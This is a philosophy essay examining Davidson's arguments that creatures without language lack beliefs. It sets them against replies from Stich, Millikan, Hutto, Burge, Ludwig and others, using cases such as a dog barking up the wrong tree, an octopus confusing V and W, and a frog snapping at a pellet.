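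According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson's holism means that nothing entitles us to say the dog's belief is about a cat unless the dog has many other beliefs about cats. Without them, we could equally say that the belief is about a cat's surface, its appearance or one stage in its history. Davidson adds in the 1994 lecture that we have no reason to suppose a creature thinks in terms of *objects* unless it has the ideas of "some" and "all". A person can show that she means one lasting cat by saying that some cat was here yesterday and that today's cat is the same one. The dog can't say this, but it does keep looking for a cat it can no longer see. That makes sense if the dog takes the cat to be something that continues to exist out of sight, and much less sense if it is interested only in an appearance. This isn't conclusive, but it means that the dog's behaviour doesn't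 fit all these descriptions equally well.

### Fido's bone

Stich's deeper objection to Armstrong is that there may be no exact content to discover, however long psychologists work at it. In his example, a dog called Fido sees his master bury a meaty bone in the back yard and goes out to dig it up.

Stich first makes a strong case that Fido has beliefs. A man sees his wife put some beer in the refrigerator. Some hours later, while eating salty crisps, he says he would like a beer and goes to the refrigerator. We can hardly imagine explaining this without mentioning what he wants and where he thinks the beer is. We can tell the same story about Fido, with a few details changed to suit a dog. Given how closely people and dogs are related, it would be remarkable if beliefs and desires explained the man's behaviour but not the dog's.

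Stich then makes the case against. Fido has no idea what bones are for or where they come from. He would not recognize the tiny bones of the middle ear, or show any interest in chewing a blue whale's collarbone. He can't tell a real bone from a plastic one covered in suitably flavoured soy protein, and nobody could explain the difference to him. If a human were this ignorant about bones, Stich says, we would hesitate to say he believed there was a bone in the yard. The same argument applies to meat, yards and burying. We then seem unable to say what Fido believes, and it is odd to explain his digging by a belief whose content we cannot state.

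Stich concludes that the question is moot, and that learning more about dogs would not settle it, because of how we assign content to beliefs. We report a belief with a sentence of our own, and "there is a bone in the yard" is connected to many other things we believe about bones. The sentence fits a neighbour whose beliefs about bones resemble ours, but it fits little about Fido beyond his digging. Couto quotes the answer Stich borrowed from his young son, "A little bit they do. And a little bit they don't," and takes Davidson to be on Stich's side.

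Stich's comparison with an ignorant human is less damaging than it looks. If a man treated bones only as things to chew, we might well deny that he had our concept of a bone. But if he saw someone bury one and went to dig it up, we would still say that he thought there was something to chew under that patch of ground. We could describe Fido's belief the same way, without crediting either of them with our concept of a bone. Stich could answer that "chew" and "ground" also have connections that Fido lacks. That is true of any English word, so our reports of what dogs believe may always attribute slightly too much to them. An inexact report can still be useful. If we say "He thinks it's under the rose bush", we can predict where Fido will dig and check whether he is right.

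Fellows, in *Animal Belief*, allows that reports of what a dog believes may be the best explanation we have, but denies that they are literally true. If Mary takes a piece of bone-shaped plastic on the lawn for a bone, she has a false belief. Fellows says that Fido, rushing up to the same piece of plastic, doesn't believe that it is a bone, even if we can best explain his behaviour by supposing that he did at first.

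Davidson supports this distinction with the example of a heat-seeking missile. Someone who knew nothing about missiles might have no better explanation of its movements than that it wanted to destroy an aeroplane and believed it could do so by moving as it did. She might be justified in saying so, but she would be wrong. Davidson's better explanation is that the missile's designers wanted to destroy aeroplanes and built it to move that way. He acknowledges that a dog's range of behaviour is much more like ours than a missile's is, and that we often have no better explanation of what a dog does. The example therefore shows only that a useful explanation can be false. To show that it is false to explain a dog's behaviour by attributing beliefs to it, Davidson needs some condition on thought that the dog fails to meet.

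### Thoughts without words

In *Animals, thoughts and concepts*, Hans-Johann Glock (2000) accepts much of what Davidson says about description and background belief, but thinks it leaves room for simple thoughts in animals. He calls this an intermediate position. He adds that even our reports of simple thoughts fit animals awkwardly, because the language we use has connections that go beyond anything the animal does. On this view, we might say that the dog thinks the cat is up there, but not that it thinks the cat will come down next Tuesday. The dog can express the first thought by looking up into the branches, but it is hard to imagine what it could do to express the second.

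Glock's position explains why the person at the window seems right even though Davidson's questions about the oldest tree seem absurd. But Davidson can ask what makes a simple thought a thought. A hummingbird visiting a red flower is also doing something simple, and Davidson denies that it thinks anything. Glock needs a way to separate thought from other simple behavior that doesn't depend on our finding it more natural to say that dogs think than that hummingbirds do.

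Bermúdez offers a more definite account, known as success semantics. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a true belief leads a creature to act in a way that will satisfy its desire. We can therefore find out what the dog believes by asking what would have to be true for its action to get it what it wants. The dog wants the cat and goes to the oak. Going there would bring it closer to the cat only if the cat were in the oak, so the dog believes that the cat is in the oak. This gives the belief truth conditions without asking whether the dog knows that trees need water.

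Bermúdez's method has difficulties. We have to know what the dog wants before we can work out what it believes, and what it wants is no more obvious. If it only wanted a good chase, it had already succeeded when it reached the oak. We must also separate what the dog believes from the other things its success depends on. Dogs can't climb, so it would probably not have caught the cat even if the cat had been in the oak. Nor does success depend on how the dog thinks of the tree, since the oak is also the oldest tree in sight and the dog would go to the same place either way. From this method, then, we can learn at most *where* the dog thinks the cat is. Davidson would say that this falls short of a belief as fine-grained as ours. But the question was whether the dog could be wrong about something, and a belief about where the cat is would be enough for that.

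Starzak and Newen, in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, reject both Davidson's argument and Stich's. They argue that the strongest version of the argument makes belief too intellectual. They propose four criteria for belief that researchers can investigate. The first, according to Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *What it means when animals have beliefs* (2020), is the flexible use of information about the world. Malcolm's dog shows little flexibility while it barks at the oak. It would show more if it circled the trees, listened, and tried the maple. Davidson could accept all of this as evidence that the dog is clever and still deny that cleverness amounts to belief, as he does with creatures that learn complicated routines.

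### Fodor and Lepore against holism

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore attacked holism itself in *Holism: A Shopper's Guide* (1992). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they object that no two people share all their background beliefs about anything. If the content of a belief depends on all of them, no two people ever believe the same thing. A zookeeper and a visitor who both cry "Snake!" would have different beliefs, because the zookeeper knows much more about snakes. They could not disagree about whether it was a snake either, since neither would be denying what the other said.

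In his lecture, Davidson responds to the book by denying that holism makes every belief change whenever one does. He offers two comparisons. If we tighten one thread of a spider's web, many parts of the web move, but we can adjust the tension elsewhere to keep most of them where they were. When a passenger changes seats on an aeroplane, the position of everything on board changes relative to the centre of gravity, but another passenger can reverse this by moving the opposite way. More importantly, Davidson denies that two people need identical thoughts to think alike. He holds that when we say they have the same thought, we mean that their states of mind are similar enough for each to interpret the other.

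This is a good answer for the zookeeper and the visitor, who agree on most things about snakes and can ask each other about the rest. But it weakens the case against attributing beliefs to the dog. If sharing a belief only requires enough similarity, the dog's state may be similar enough to ours for us to say that it thinks the cat is up the oak. It probably is similar enough for predicting where the dog will look.

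Davidson's standard is stricter than this, because he says that *each* must be able to interpret the other. The person at the window can make some sense of the dog, but the dog can't interpret her talk about trees. That would exclude the dog however many beliefs about trees it had. But this requirement is about communication and doesn't follow from the claim that beliefs depend on one another. Someone could accept everything Davidson says about black snakes and still think that a creature that talks to nobody has a small network of beliefs.

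### Partial understanding

Davidson says that thought comes in degrees. On page 12 of the book he sees "little point in deciding just where thought begins", and he allows that a creature can satisfy some of the conditions for thought without having fully developed thought. If understanding can be partial, perhaps belief can be too. A partial belief would have only some of the connections a full belief has, and so a less definite content. It would not have to be held with less confidence, since the dog barks as if it had no doubts.

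People often believe things they only partly understand. A child may believe that her parents have a mortgage when all she knows is that it involves the house and the bank. She could not say what would make her belief true. We still use the word "mortgage" to report her belief, partly because she learned the word from adults who know what it means and can explain more to her. A dog has no such help, so whatever content its belief has must come from what it can do.

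Malcolm's dog could show some understanding of what it is for a cat to be up a tree by waiting at the foot of the tree, looking up instead of digging, moving to the maple when it heard a mew, and giving up once it saw the cat run off along a wall. None of this has anything to do with whether trees burn or need water. Davidson says that some connections matter more to a belief than others. If so, the fact that cats can climb out of reach should matter more than botany to a belief about where a cat has gone.

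This would be partial evidence of the understanding Davidson asks for before we attribute a belief about the sun. He still resists the conclusion that the dog has a partial belief. In *Rational Animals* he allows borderline cases, but says that because propositional attitudes come in large sets, there is a great difference between having one and having none. In a later essay he says the important question is whether animals have concepts at all, not whether they have simpler ones than ours. He also remarked in 1999 that we have ways of describing mindless nature and thought, but no way of describing what lies between them.

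Holism doesn't settle whether the dog belongs in that middle region or outside thought altogether. A belief may need many others, but Davidson doesn't specify how many or which ones, and a dog may have more of them than he supposes. He concedes in *Rational Animals* that his points about description and background belief don't prove that thought needs language, but only suggest that there can hardly be much thought without it. To exclude the dog, he relies on the further claim that a creature with beliefs must have the concept of belief, and so must know that what it believes may be false. The dog barking at the oak may well be wrong about where the cat is, but its barking gives no sign that it knows it could be mistaken.

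## An octopus that confuses V and W

Davidson reserves the word "concept" for cases in which it makes clear sense to speak of a mistake from the creature's own point of view, and not only from that of an intelligent observer. The earthworm that eats poison makes no mistake of this kind. On page 8 of *Problems of Rationality* he adds that even a creature that can learn to avoid certain foods doesn't, for that reason alone, have the concept of being edible. Most people, by contrast, would say that the dog at the oak is wrong whether or not it knows that it could be.

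The earthworm is an easy case, because hardly anyone thinks worms have beliefs about food. In "What Thought Requires" (2001), a later essay in the same book, Davidson considers a much cleverer animal. People can train octopuses to respond differently to the letters V and W. Suppose an octopus trained to choose the W one day chooses the V and gets no reward. Davidson lets us say that the octopus erred, as long as we mean only that it didn't do what we had in mind. He denies that we have any reason to think it mistook the V for a W.

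### Any response fits some rule

Davidson's reason comes from Wittgenstein, who observed that whatever someone does can be made to accord with some rule. Suppose the octopus has chosen the W a hundred times in a row and then chooses a V. The trainer records one error, but the octopus has made no errors under some other rules. If the Ws were wider than the Vs, and the last V was unusually large, the octopus may have been choosing any shape wider than six centimetres. Or it may have been choosing Ws in the morning and Vs in the afternoon, if only the last trial took place in the afternoon.

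The trainer can test whether width matters by showing the octopus narrow Ws and wide Vs. If it still chooses the Ws, she can rule out width. But however many tests she runs, other rules will fit everything the octopus has done so far. Considering its dispositions as well doesn't help, since a disposition to choose a V in murky water is as real as any other. *Externalisms* makes the same point about fake cows. A creature needs only a thoughtless disposition to tell cows from other things, and another to treat cows and fake cows alike, so a creature that treats them alike hasn't necessarily confused them.

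The trainer may object that these rules are silly. If the octopus chooses the V mostly when it is tired, and also does worse at all its other tasks then, the natural explanation is that its performance has lapsed. A psychologist would probably say so, and would have good evidence. Davidson would answer that when we call its performance "worse", we are still judging the octopus by our way of grouping the cards. He writes that "the judgment of resemblance is ours, not that of the octopus". In his view, the creature itself must be able to recognize the error, and we can't explain error by counting every departure from the classifications we find natural as a mistake.

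That last step goes further than the argument about rules. If the argument works, it shows that the octopus's record doesn't determine how it sorts the cards. Something else might, without the octopus having to recognize its own errors. Davidson looks for the missing standard in other people, while several of his opponents look for it in evolution or the science of perception.

### Two people and a lion

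In a 1982 book about Wittgenstein, Saul Kripke had already suggested that a learner makes a mistake when she applies a word differently from her teacher. Davidson thinks this is incomplete, because it doesn't distinguish a learner who misapplies the teacher's concept from one who correctly applies a different concept. In *Externalisms* he also asks why anyone ought to go on as others do. Other people can punish me if I don't, but from the punishment I can learn only that they dislike what I did. Someone who understands the difference between being right and following the crowd will sometimes change her mind because a different view fits her new observations better, even if nobody disagrees with her. Davidson points out that an observer could see her do this.

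Davidson calls his own proposal triangulation, after the surveying method. Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, quotes Davidson's comparison with a man bolted to the earth. The man can tell an object's direction but not its distance. If he could move, he could sight the object from two places and work out how far away it is. Davidson thinks we get the idea of an objective world in a similar way, except that the second viewpoint must belong to someone else.

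He describes the simplest case in four steps.

1. Two people see a lion, and each hides behind a tree.
2. They can also see each other, so each can connect the lion with the other's hiding.
3. After this has happened a few times, one of them sees the other hide when he can't see a lion himself, and he hides too.
4. One day both see the same lion, but the light is poor or a tree is in the way, and one of them reacts as he normally does to a gazelle.

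When the octopus chose the V, only the trainer could compare its choice with what she expected. In the last step, two people whose reactions usually occur together react differently, and they can notice the mismatch themselves. Davidson thinks this allows for the idea of error.

Triangulation is also meant to settle what they are reacting to. The lion reflects light, which enters their eyes and makes their nerves fire. If there were only one person, we could say he was responding to the lion, the light or the firing of his nerves. But two people don't share nerves or the light that enters their eyes, and Davidson says the lion is the nearest thing they do share. *Externalisms* gives a similar example with lionesses. An observer who sees one lioness stalking a gazelle picks out the gazelle as the object of her attention because it catches his own eye. If two lionesses hunt together, watching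 each other as well as the gazelle, he can instead look for the common cause of their reactions.

The two creatures must be very alike for this to work. Both have to group lions together, and each has to group together the other's reactions to lions. They must also connect those reactions with something else in the world, which a bird need not do just to keep its place in a flock.

Davidson concedes that triangulation is necessary but not sufficient for thought. He mentions primates that have different calls for eagles, snakes and lions. When one of them calls, the others hide, run or climb a tree, depending on the danger, even if they haven't seen it. He also describes an African bird that leads people to beehives, corrects their course when they stray, and eats some of the honey after they break open the hive. The bird, the people and the hive form a triangle, but Davidson sees no reason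 to think the bird has any idea of a false belief or a failed intention. The triangle also doesn't show who is wrong when two reactions differ. Davidson says he aims only to make sense of there being a norm, not to identify it.

Davidson says that thought also requires language, but he calls this answer unhelpful because anything with language already thinks. He doesn't believe anyone can explain thought in terms that don't already involve it. When a learner goes on differently from her teacher, the difference leaves room for the idea of error, but he says we probably can't explain how that idea arises.

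### A learner who calls a bull a cow

Language gives an observer evidence that the octopus can't provide, even if it doesn't explain how thought began. Suppose a child looks at a bull and says, "That's a cow." She may have our concept of a cow and be misapplying it. Or she may use "cow" for bulls as well, in which case she is right about the animal and only her vocabulary is unusual. Davidson thinks nothing she or her teacher does with this one sentence can show which is true. Nor would it help if everyone around her also called the bull a cow, since they might all be making the same mistake or using the same broader concept.

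More sentences give the teacher more evidence of what the child means. Suppose she also learns to say "That's an udder". Her teacher can test whether she agrees to this when looking at a cow, and usually not when looking at a bull. If she does, he can find out how she connects the two words, perhaps by leading the bull round so that she can see its underside. If she says that it can't be a cow because it has no udder, she probably had our concept and misapplied it. If she agrees that it has no udder but still calls it a cow, her word probably covers both sexes. Davidson doesn't spell out this last stage, but he does say that we get powerful clues from what a speaker treats as evidence for what.

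Although a sceptic could raise the same doubt about "udder", any unusual interpretation of "cow" now has to fit what the child says about udders too, and soon what she says about milk and calves. Holism about belief made it hard to say what the dog thought, but it helps here because each new connection rules out some of the alternative interpretations.

Davidson gives more weight to the stage when the child learns to explain her errors. She learns to say that something looks green when it is blue, that a large man in the distance seems small, or that she thought she saw an oasis. If she says of the bull, "I thought it was a cow," she tells us that she made a mistake and which concept she misapplied.

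She can't make such mistakes in her first lessons. If her teacher points at a fake cow and says "cow", she acquires a different concept from the teacher's rather than learning the teacher's concept badly. From her point of view, the first examples determine what the word applies to, so she has no standard yet by which they could be wrong. *Externalisms* treats these early lessons as a kind of conditioning that leads towards language but isn't yet language.

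The trainer could try something like the udder test on her octopus. A W has a point in the middle that a V lacks. If the octopus seized a raised V, felt for the middle point and let go, she would have some evidence that it had been trying to get a W. On the middle reading of "believe falsely", this would support attributing a belief to it. Davidson would still want a sign that the octopus knew it had been wrong.

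### A frog that snaps at a pellet

Many philosophers think that a creature can be in a false state without any idea of falsehood. Their usual example is a frog, which shoots out its tongue at small, dark, moving things. In a pond these are mostly flies, but the frog will also snap at a pellet thrown past it. If its inner state represents a fly, the state is false when there is only a pellet. But we need a reason to say that the state represents a fly, other than our own way of sorting things.

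Fred Dretske, whose paper "Misrepresentation" appeared in 1986, and Ruth Millikan both looked for that reason in what the state is for. Hutto, in *NonConceptual Content and Objectivity*, explains and partly defends Millikan's account. On her view, a biological device has the function of doing whatever its ancestors did that explains why such devices spread. A device can have a function that it rarely performs. A sperm's tail is for reaching an egg, though very few sperm reach one. In the same way, the frog's detector could still be for catching flies in a laboratory where people threw it only pellets. Millikan focuses on the parts of the animal that use the detector's signal, here the tongue and the stomach. Frogs with such detectors survived because, often enough, the tongue brought back food. When it brings back a pellet, the system has failed, even if the frog never notices.

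This gives a standard that comes from neither the observer nor the frog. In "The Problem of Objectivity", Davidson imagines a robot built to survive among competitors and bad weather. He says its mistakes would be mistakes only from our point of view, because we designed it for our own purpose. But nobody designed the frog, and its ancestors lived or starved regardless of what anyone thought about them, so Millikan can answer the complaint that the error is only in the observer's mind.

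Jerry Fodor objected that evolution doesn't determine whether a frog's detector is for flies or for black dots. Where the frog's ancestors lived, most small, dark, moving things were flies. A frog that snapped at such things got fed, and detecting flies and detecting dots explain its success equally well. If the detector is for dots, a frog that snaps at a pellet has responded correctly. As with the octopus, the same response is an error on one description and correct on another, and both descriptions fit the record.

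Hutto replies on Millikan's behalf that the frogs survived because the flies were nutritious, so a full explanation of why the detector spread has to mention flies. Karen Neander, who also bases content on biological function, objects that if only what benefits the frog can satisfy its state, then a frog that snaps at a fly carrying a deadly virus has misrepresented something, even though its eyes worked well. She prefers the most specific description of the detector's own job, which is to pick out small, dark, moving things. On her view, a healthy frog that snaps at a pellet makes no error, though a sick frog that snaps at a snail might. Hutto answers that the same reasoning leads from small, dark, moving things to the pattern on the frog's retina, because the frog detects those things by responding to that pattern. If the state is about the pattern, it no longer represents anything outside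 the frog.

Even philosophers who agree that function determines content disagree about whether the frog is wrong about the pellet. This makes the frog a less obvious counterexample to Davidson than it first appears, though there may still be a right answer.

The octopus is harder still, since none of its ancestors gained anything by telling V from W. Millikan allows new states to inherit functions from old ones. A bee's dance may point in a direction no bee has pointed before, but it still has the function of sending other bees that way, because dances in general have the function of sending bees to nectar. She could perhaps say that octopuses learn in order to find food, so whatever this octopus learned has the function of picking out the card that brings food. On that view, the octopus was wrong to choose the V. But its choice would have been just as wrong if the trainer had run out of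 food, which has nothing to do with the letter.

Hutto accepts a modest version of Millikan's view. He says the frog's state can be correct or incorrect, but not true or false. A person can believe that there is a fly in front of her without believing that there is a small dark object there, or the other way round. Nothing the frog does separates these thoughts, so Hutto thinks its state expresses no definite proposition. He thinks the state is directed at an opportunity to eat, although he warns that even "eatable" is our concept, not the frog's. A frog that snaps at a pellet can respond wrongly in a way that a mere mechanism can't, but it hasn't mistaken the pellet for a fly.

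Millikan calls such states true or false, but she doesn't credit the frog with a human belief either. She lists several differences between our representations and those of simpler animals, including that we draw logical inferences and avoid contradictions. She and Hutto therefore disagree with Davidson less about belief than about simpler states, which he regards as mere dispositions but they think can go wrong by a standard of their own.

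### Burge on perception

Tyler Burge's answer to Davidson relies on perception instead of function. Davidson directed Burge's dissertation at Princeton, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*. In a 1986 paper, Burge argued that the content of a perceptual belief is its usual or normal cause. My belief that there is a lion in front of me is about lions because lions normally cause beliefs of that kind.

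On page 142, Davidson objects that this doesn't tell us which cause matters. Whenever a lion causes the belief, so does the light travelling from the lion to the eye, and so does the stimulation of the sense organs. Any of these could be the normal cause, and each would give the belief a different content. Burge had replied that we can describe the relevant patterns of stimulation only as the ones that lions produce. Davidson thinks this shows only that we have a concept of lions and no single concept for those patterns. The concepts we have make no difference to nature, and we can't use them to explain how a creature comes to have any concepts.

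Davidson also objects that Burge gives no account of error. If fake cows sometimes cause the same belief as real ones, we need to know why the belief is a false one about cows instead of a true one about cows and fakes. We can't settle this by listing the belief's causes, because the list would include the fakes too.

Davidson may not have been entirely fair to Burge. In a note on a 1987 essay, Davidson thanked him for having "generously tried to correct my understanding of his work". Burge later set out his own view at much greater length in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), which a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* praises for combining philosophy with a wide range of empirical sciences.

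In that book, according to Schwarz's *Review of Tyler Burge*, Burge treats perception as the most fundamental kind of representation. A perceiving animal attributes properties to objects around it. It can do this without language or knowledge of what makes something an object of that kind. According to *Critical notice of Origins of Objectivity, by Tyler Burge* (2012), Burge holds that such states are by nature correct or incorrect. He denies that we can reduce them to reliable causation, information-carrying or biological function. He therefore disagrees with Millikan about what makes a state representational and with Davidson about what a creature needs in order to be wrong.

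Burge's mark of perception is constancy, the ability to register a thing's size, shape or colour as the same while the stimulation it produces changes. Suppose our frog snaps at fly-sized objects whether they are near or far, but ignores a larger, more distant object that casts the same image on its retina as a nearby fly. The frog then seems to respond to the size of the object rather than the size of the image. This gives us a reason to say that its state is about something in front of it, and the reason doesn't depend on a second frog or on which words we have.

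Davidson could reply that some complicated condition of the frog's nerves is also present every time it snaps, and that we are again choosing the object because we find it more natural. Burge has a better answer than he had in 1986. Psychologists explain how an animal sees by describing how it arrives at the size or distance of things from changing stimulation. If these explanations succeed, they give us a reason to pick the object, which our vocabulary alone did not do.

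Even with constancy, though, the frog may perceive the pellet accurately, because a fly-sized pellet is small and moving. A better case for Burge would be a frog that snapped short of a fly because an experimenter had put a lens in front of its eyes. The frog's state would represent the fly as nearer than it was, and would be incorrect whether or not the frog could suspect it.

Davidson accepts much of what Burge's view of perception requires. In "Externalisms", he says that human beings are born able to recognize colours in changing light and shapes from different angles, before they learn any words for them. In "What Thought Requires", he allows that animals see, hear and smell many things, and denies only that they perceive *that* anything is the case. If Burge is right, Davidson was wrong to think that nothing can be objectively correct or incorrect for a creature until it communicates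 with others. But a frog could misperceive the distance of a fly without having any beliefs about flies, so Burge's view doesn't settle which creatures have beliefs.

### What the second person adds

Burge's frog needs no companion, but we can also ask whether a companion would help Davidson explain what fixes the object of a thought. Ludwig (2020), in *Triangulating on Thought and Norms*, describes two people on a couch watching television. The nearest common cause of their reactions is the light in front of the screen, but they are more likely to be thinking about the screen, or about events on the other side of the world. Their reactions also have earlier common causes, including the signal in the cable box and the Big Bang. So the nearest cause two people share is not always what they are thinking about.

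When a child learns the word "table", she and her teacher each find tables similar, and the teacher finds the child's responses to tables similar. Davidson's account depends on these similarities but does little to explain them. Hutto explains them by evolution, which has shaped members of the same species to respond to much the same features of the world. A child and her teacher can therefore respond alike before the child has any concepts.

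This makes triangulation easier to believe in, but it doesn't provide the idea of error. Two frogs from the same pond have also evolved to respond alike, and they will both snap at the pellet. Hutto agrees with Davidson that the child must do more. She must come to recognize that her teacher's responses are like her own, and learn to act on what other people say as well as to speak herself.

It is hard to explain how she does this without assuming that she already thinks. Robert Myers and Claudine Verheggen address this difficulty in *Donald Davidson's Triangulation Argument* (2016). Verheggen, who wrote the part about thought and meaning, gives up some of Davidson's claims. As Ludwig reports, she holds that creatures that merely react to an object and to each other, like the two lionesses, are no better off than a creature on its own, because their reactions don't settle which of the object's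 many aspects they are reacting to. In her view, only creatures that talk to each other and have the concept of objectivity can settle this.

Verheggen's example is a woman who has always lived alone and regularly finds blackberries on a certain bush. One day she finds none. She might conclude that the bush is now bare, or that she took a wrong turn and this is a different bush. Verheggen argues that whichever she concludes will seem right to her, and that she has no objective way to decide. If two people go picking together, one may insist that it is the same bush while the other says they took a wrong turn. Neither can settle this alone, so they have to work it out together, which requires them to distinguish what seems right from what is right.

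Ludwig objects that this assumes what it is supposed to explain. People who disagree about a bush already have thoughts about it and already know that one of them may be wrong. If the woman on her own has the same abilities, she too can discover that she was wrong, since choosing a bad path will often have consequences. If the pair don't start with these abilities, we still need to know how they acquire them by meeting.

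Verheggen defends triangulation by arguing that it fixes what people mean and provides the concept of objectivity at the same time, rather than fixing meaning first, because nobody's words have a definite meaning until she has that concept. In *Davidson's Semantic Externalism*, Verheggen (2018) maintains that the work on triangulation vindicates Davidson's earlier assumption that having a language requires the concept of objectivity. If thought can't be reduced to anything simpler, we should expect some circularity, and Davidson acknowledged this when he called his own answer unhelpful.

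This is a fair reply to anyone who wants a recipe for making thought out of mindless reactions, but Ludwig is asking for less. He wants to know what the behaviour of two people has that the behaviour of one lacks, when it is described without assuming that they think. Davidson holds that what people think depends on what they do and would do in their surroundings, so he should be able to identify a difference.

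To show that there may be none, Ludwig imagines that by a quantum fluke some sand, sea water and coconuts on a desert island form an exact physical duplicate of you, whom he calls Robin. She has never spoken to anyone. She appears to build a shelter, to be disappointed by an empty blackberry bush, and to spell out "HELP" in stones on the beach. If a rescuer arrived, she would greet him in what sounded like fluent English. We could interpret her just as we would interpret you in her place.

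Perhaps a very different interpretation would fit Robin's behaviour equally well, in which case there is no fact about what she thinks. Ludwig then imagines that Friday, a duplicate of your best friend, has appeared on the other side of the island. If a strange interpretation fits Robin, a matching one should fit Friday. And if the ordinary interpretations of the two fit together when they meet and start arguing about blackberries, the strange ones should too, so Friday's arrival would not make Robin's thoughts any more definite.

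A defender of Davidson could insist that Robin's noises mean nothing because she has no history of talking to people. But this defence depends on her history, and we need a reason why it should matter so much. Ludwig had argued earlier that having a concept is a matter of what someone can do with it, however she acquired it. If so, a thinker might need to be able to talk to others, but would not need to have ever done so. Ludwig thinks Davidson could accept this and keep almost everything else he wanted to say.

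She may not need to be able to talk to anyone, either. Ludwig describes someone who sees what he takes to be a man on a hillside. Two minutes later, from closer up, he sees a small, withered tree in the same place. He can't consistently believe that a man was standing there, that a tree is rooted there now, and that men don't turn into trees, so he has to give up at least one of these beliefs. If he has the concept of a false belief, this is a good occasion to use it. His earlier and later views differ as two people's views might, though nobody else is present.

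The philosopher William Child similarly suggested that one person could triangulate by comparing his own responses at different times. Hutto replies that the person would have to recognize the object as the same one he saw before, and so would already need the idea of an objective world. That is a good reason to doubt that he could get the idea this way. But two people also have to recognize that they are looking at the same lion, so if Hutto's reply works against triangulating alone, it also raises a difficulty for triangulating in pairs.

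If these criticisms are right, Davidson hasn't shown that the idea of error must come from other people. They don't challenge his claim that a believer must have the idea, because Ludwig's examples are of people who either have it or behave exactly as if they did. Robin would say that she had thought there were more berries on the bush. An octopus that chooses the V and gets no food may choose differently next time, but its trainer would need more evidence to say that it had expected food and now knew it had been wrong.

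## A man surprised by an empty pocket

A man believes that he has a coin in his pocket. He turns the pocket out, finds nothing, and is surprised. Davidson uses this example in "Rational Animals" to explain what he thinks the dog and the octopus lack. He read the essay at a conference in Biel, Switzerland, in 1981, and later included it in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (2001). Before writing it, he had given at least ten talks called "Why Animals Can't Think", a title he came to call tendentious because he had argued only that creatures without language can't think. He also believed that human beings are the only creatures with language, but the coin example doesn't depend on that.

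Davidson distinguishes being surprised from being startled. A loud bang can startle someone without contradicting anything he believed, but the man with the empty pocket can be surprised only if he had believed something about the coin. Surprise also takes more than a change of belief. The man might believe at noon that he has a coin and no longer believe it at five past, without ever comparing the two states. To be surprised, he has to notice that his earlier belief conflicts with what he believes now, and conclude that he was wrong. This conclusion is a belief about one of his own beliefs, so he must have the concept of belief.

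### The argument and its supports

Davidson puts "argument" in quotation marks and warns that his reasoning can be challenged at several points. It has nine steps when written out in full, and he supports some much better than others.

| Step | Claim | What Davidson offers for it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A creature with any propositional attitude has many beliefs. | He thinks his points about holism have shown this. |
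| 2 | A creature with a general stock of beliefs is bound to be open to surprise about some things. | He asserts it, after remarking that something could always change his mind about the coin. |
| 3 | To be surprised in this way is to become aware that something one believed was false. | The coin, and the contrast with being startled |
| 4 | That awareness is a belief about a belief, and takes the concept of belief. | It follows from what such awareness is. |
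| 5 | So every creature with beliefs has the concept of belief. | It follows from steps 2 to 4. |
| 6 | The concept of belief brings with it the concept of objective truth. | A belief is the kind of state that can be correct or incorrect. |
| 7 | A creature can get the concept of objective truth only through the idea of a world it shares with others. | He confesses that he doesn't know how to show this. |
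| 8 | The idea of a shared world depends on communication in language. | He finds it "perhaps" plausible enough. |
| 9 | So only creatures with language have beliefs. | It follows from the rest. |

In step 5, Davidson claims only that someone who has beliefs must have the concept of belief and some beliefs about beliefs. He doesn't say that all thinking is self-conscious, or that the man must have been thinking about his belief while he supposed the coin was in his pocket. Most people, for example, believe the floor will hold them without ever having considered that belief. Davidson is also inclined to think that every surprise involves discovering an error, but he doesn't insist on it.

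Even in this form, the claim separates Davidson from Malcolm, who thought the dog could have beliefs without being aware that it had them. Davidson thinks a creature with no concept of a thought has no thoughts.

### Changing one's mind without thinking about it

Step 2 is the weakest point in the first half of the argument. Davidson observes that if he believes there is a coin in his pocket, something might happen that would change his mind. This is hard to deny. But he then explains that surprise involves more than a change of mind, and he needs surprise in this fuller sense. The fact that beliefs can change doesn't show that every believer can notice that a belief was false.

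Suppose a squirrel buries a nut under a bush. It comes back in winter, digs, finds nothing, and goes to its next hiding place. If it believed the nut was under the bush, it has changed its mind because of what it found. John Searle and others hold that belief requires no more openness to evidence than this. The squirrel has to respond to the empty hole, but it doesn't also have to think, "I was wrong about the nut."

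Fellows finds Davidson's argument inadequate but tries to repair it. According to Fellows, a believer must be able to tell true beliefs from false ones, and a change in what they believe from a change in the world. The empty pocket shows why the second ability matters. The man may have spent the coin yesterday and forgotten, so he has been wrong all day. Or it may have fallen through a hole a minute ago, so he was right until then. In both cases he stops believing that the coin is there, but only in the first does he have a mistaken belief from this morning to correct. To tell the cases apart, he has to consider what he would have found if he had looked earlier. Fellows argues that thinking about what would have been the case requires language, and concludes that animals can't have beliefs.

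Unlike the man, a squirrel that finds an empty hole moves on whether a jay stole the nut or the squirrel never buried one there. But a cleverer squirrel might respond differently in the two cases. If it had seen the jay at the hole, it might still trust its memory of the other hiding places and watch more closely for jays. If it had seen no thief, it might start checking its other hiding places earlier in the winter. That would be some evidence, even without speech, that it treated its own memory as a possible source of error.

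A squirrel that can't do this lacks something the man has, but it doesn't follow that the squirrel had no belief about the nut. Fellows and Davidson both treat the capacity to review one's beliefs as part of having beliefs, while a critic can regard it as an additional ability that only some believers have. Glock, who learns a good deal from Davidson's other arguments about animals, finds the claim that belief requires the concept of belief "uncompelling".

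### Arthur and the metal that wouldn't bend

Davidson took the idea of looking for surprise partly from an opponent, the philosopher Donald Weiss, who had imagined a "superdog" called Arthur. Arthur arrives alone on Earth from another planet and then hatches. He has no language and has never met another creature. People watch him through one-way mirrors.

Arthur finds a piece of shiny metal, heats it in his fire and tries to hammer it flat, but it is as hard as before. He tries again, more slowly, and fails again. He paces about, then sits without moving for fifteen minutes. Then he leaps up, piles a lot of wood on the fire, heats the metal again and hammers it out easily. Weiss thinks we would then have strong evidence that Arthur had been reflecting on his own beliefs.

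Davidson complains that Weiss's description of Arthur's movements begs the question, but he agrees that it is essential whether we can describe Arthur as surprised. If Arthur is surprised, he has beliefs and has reflected on them.

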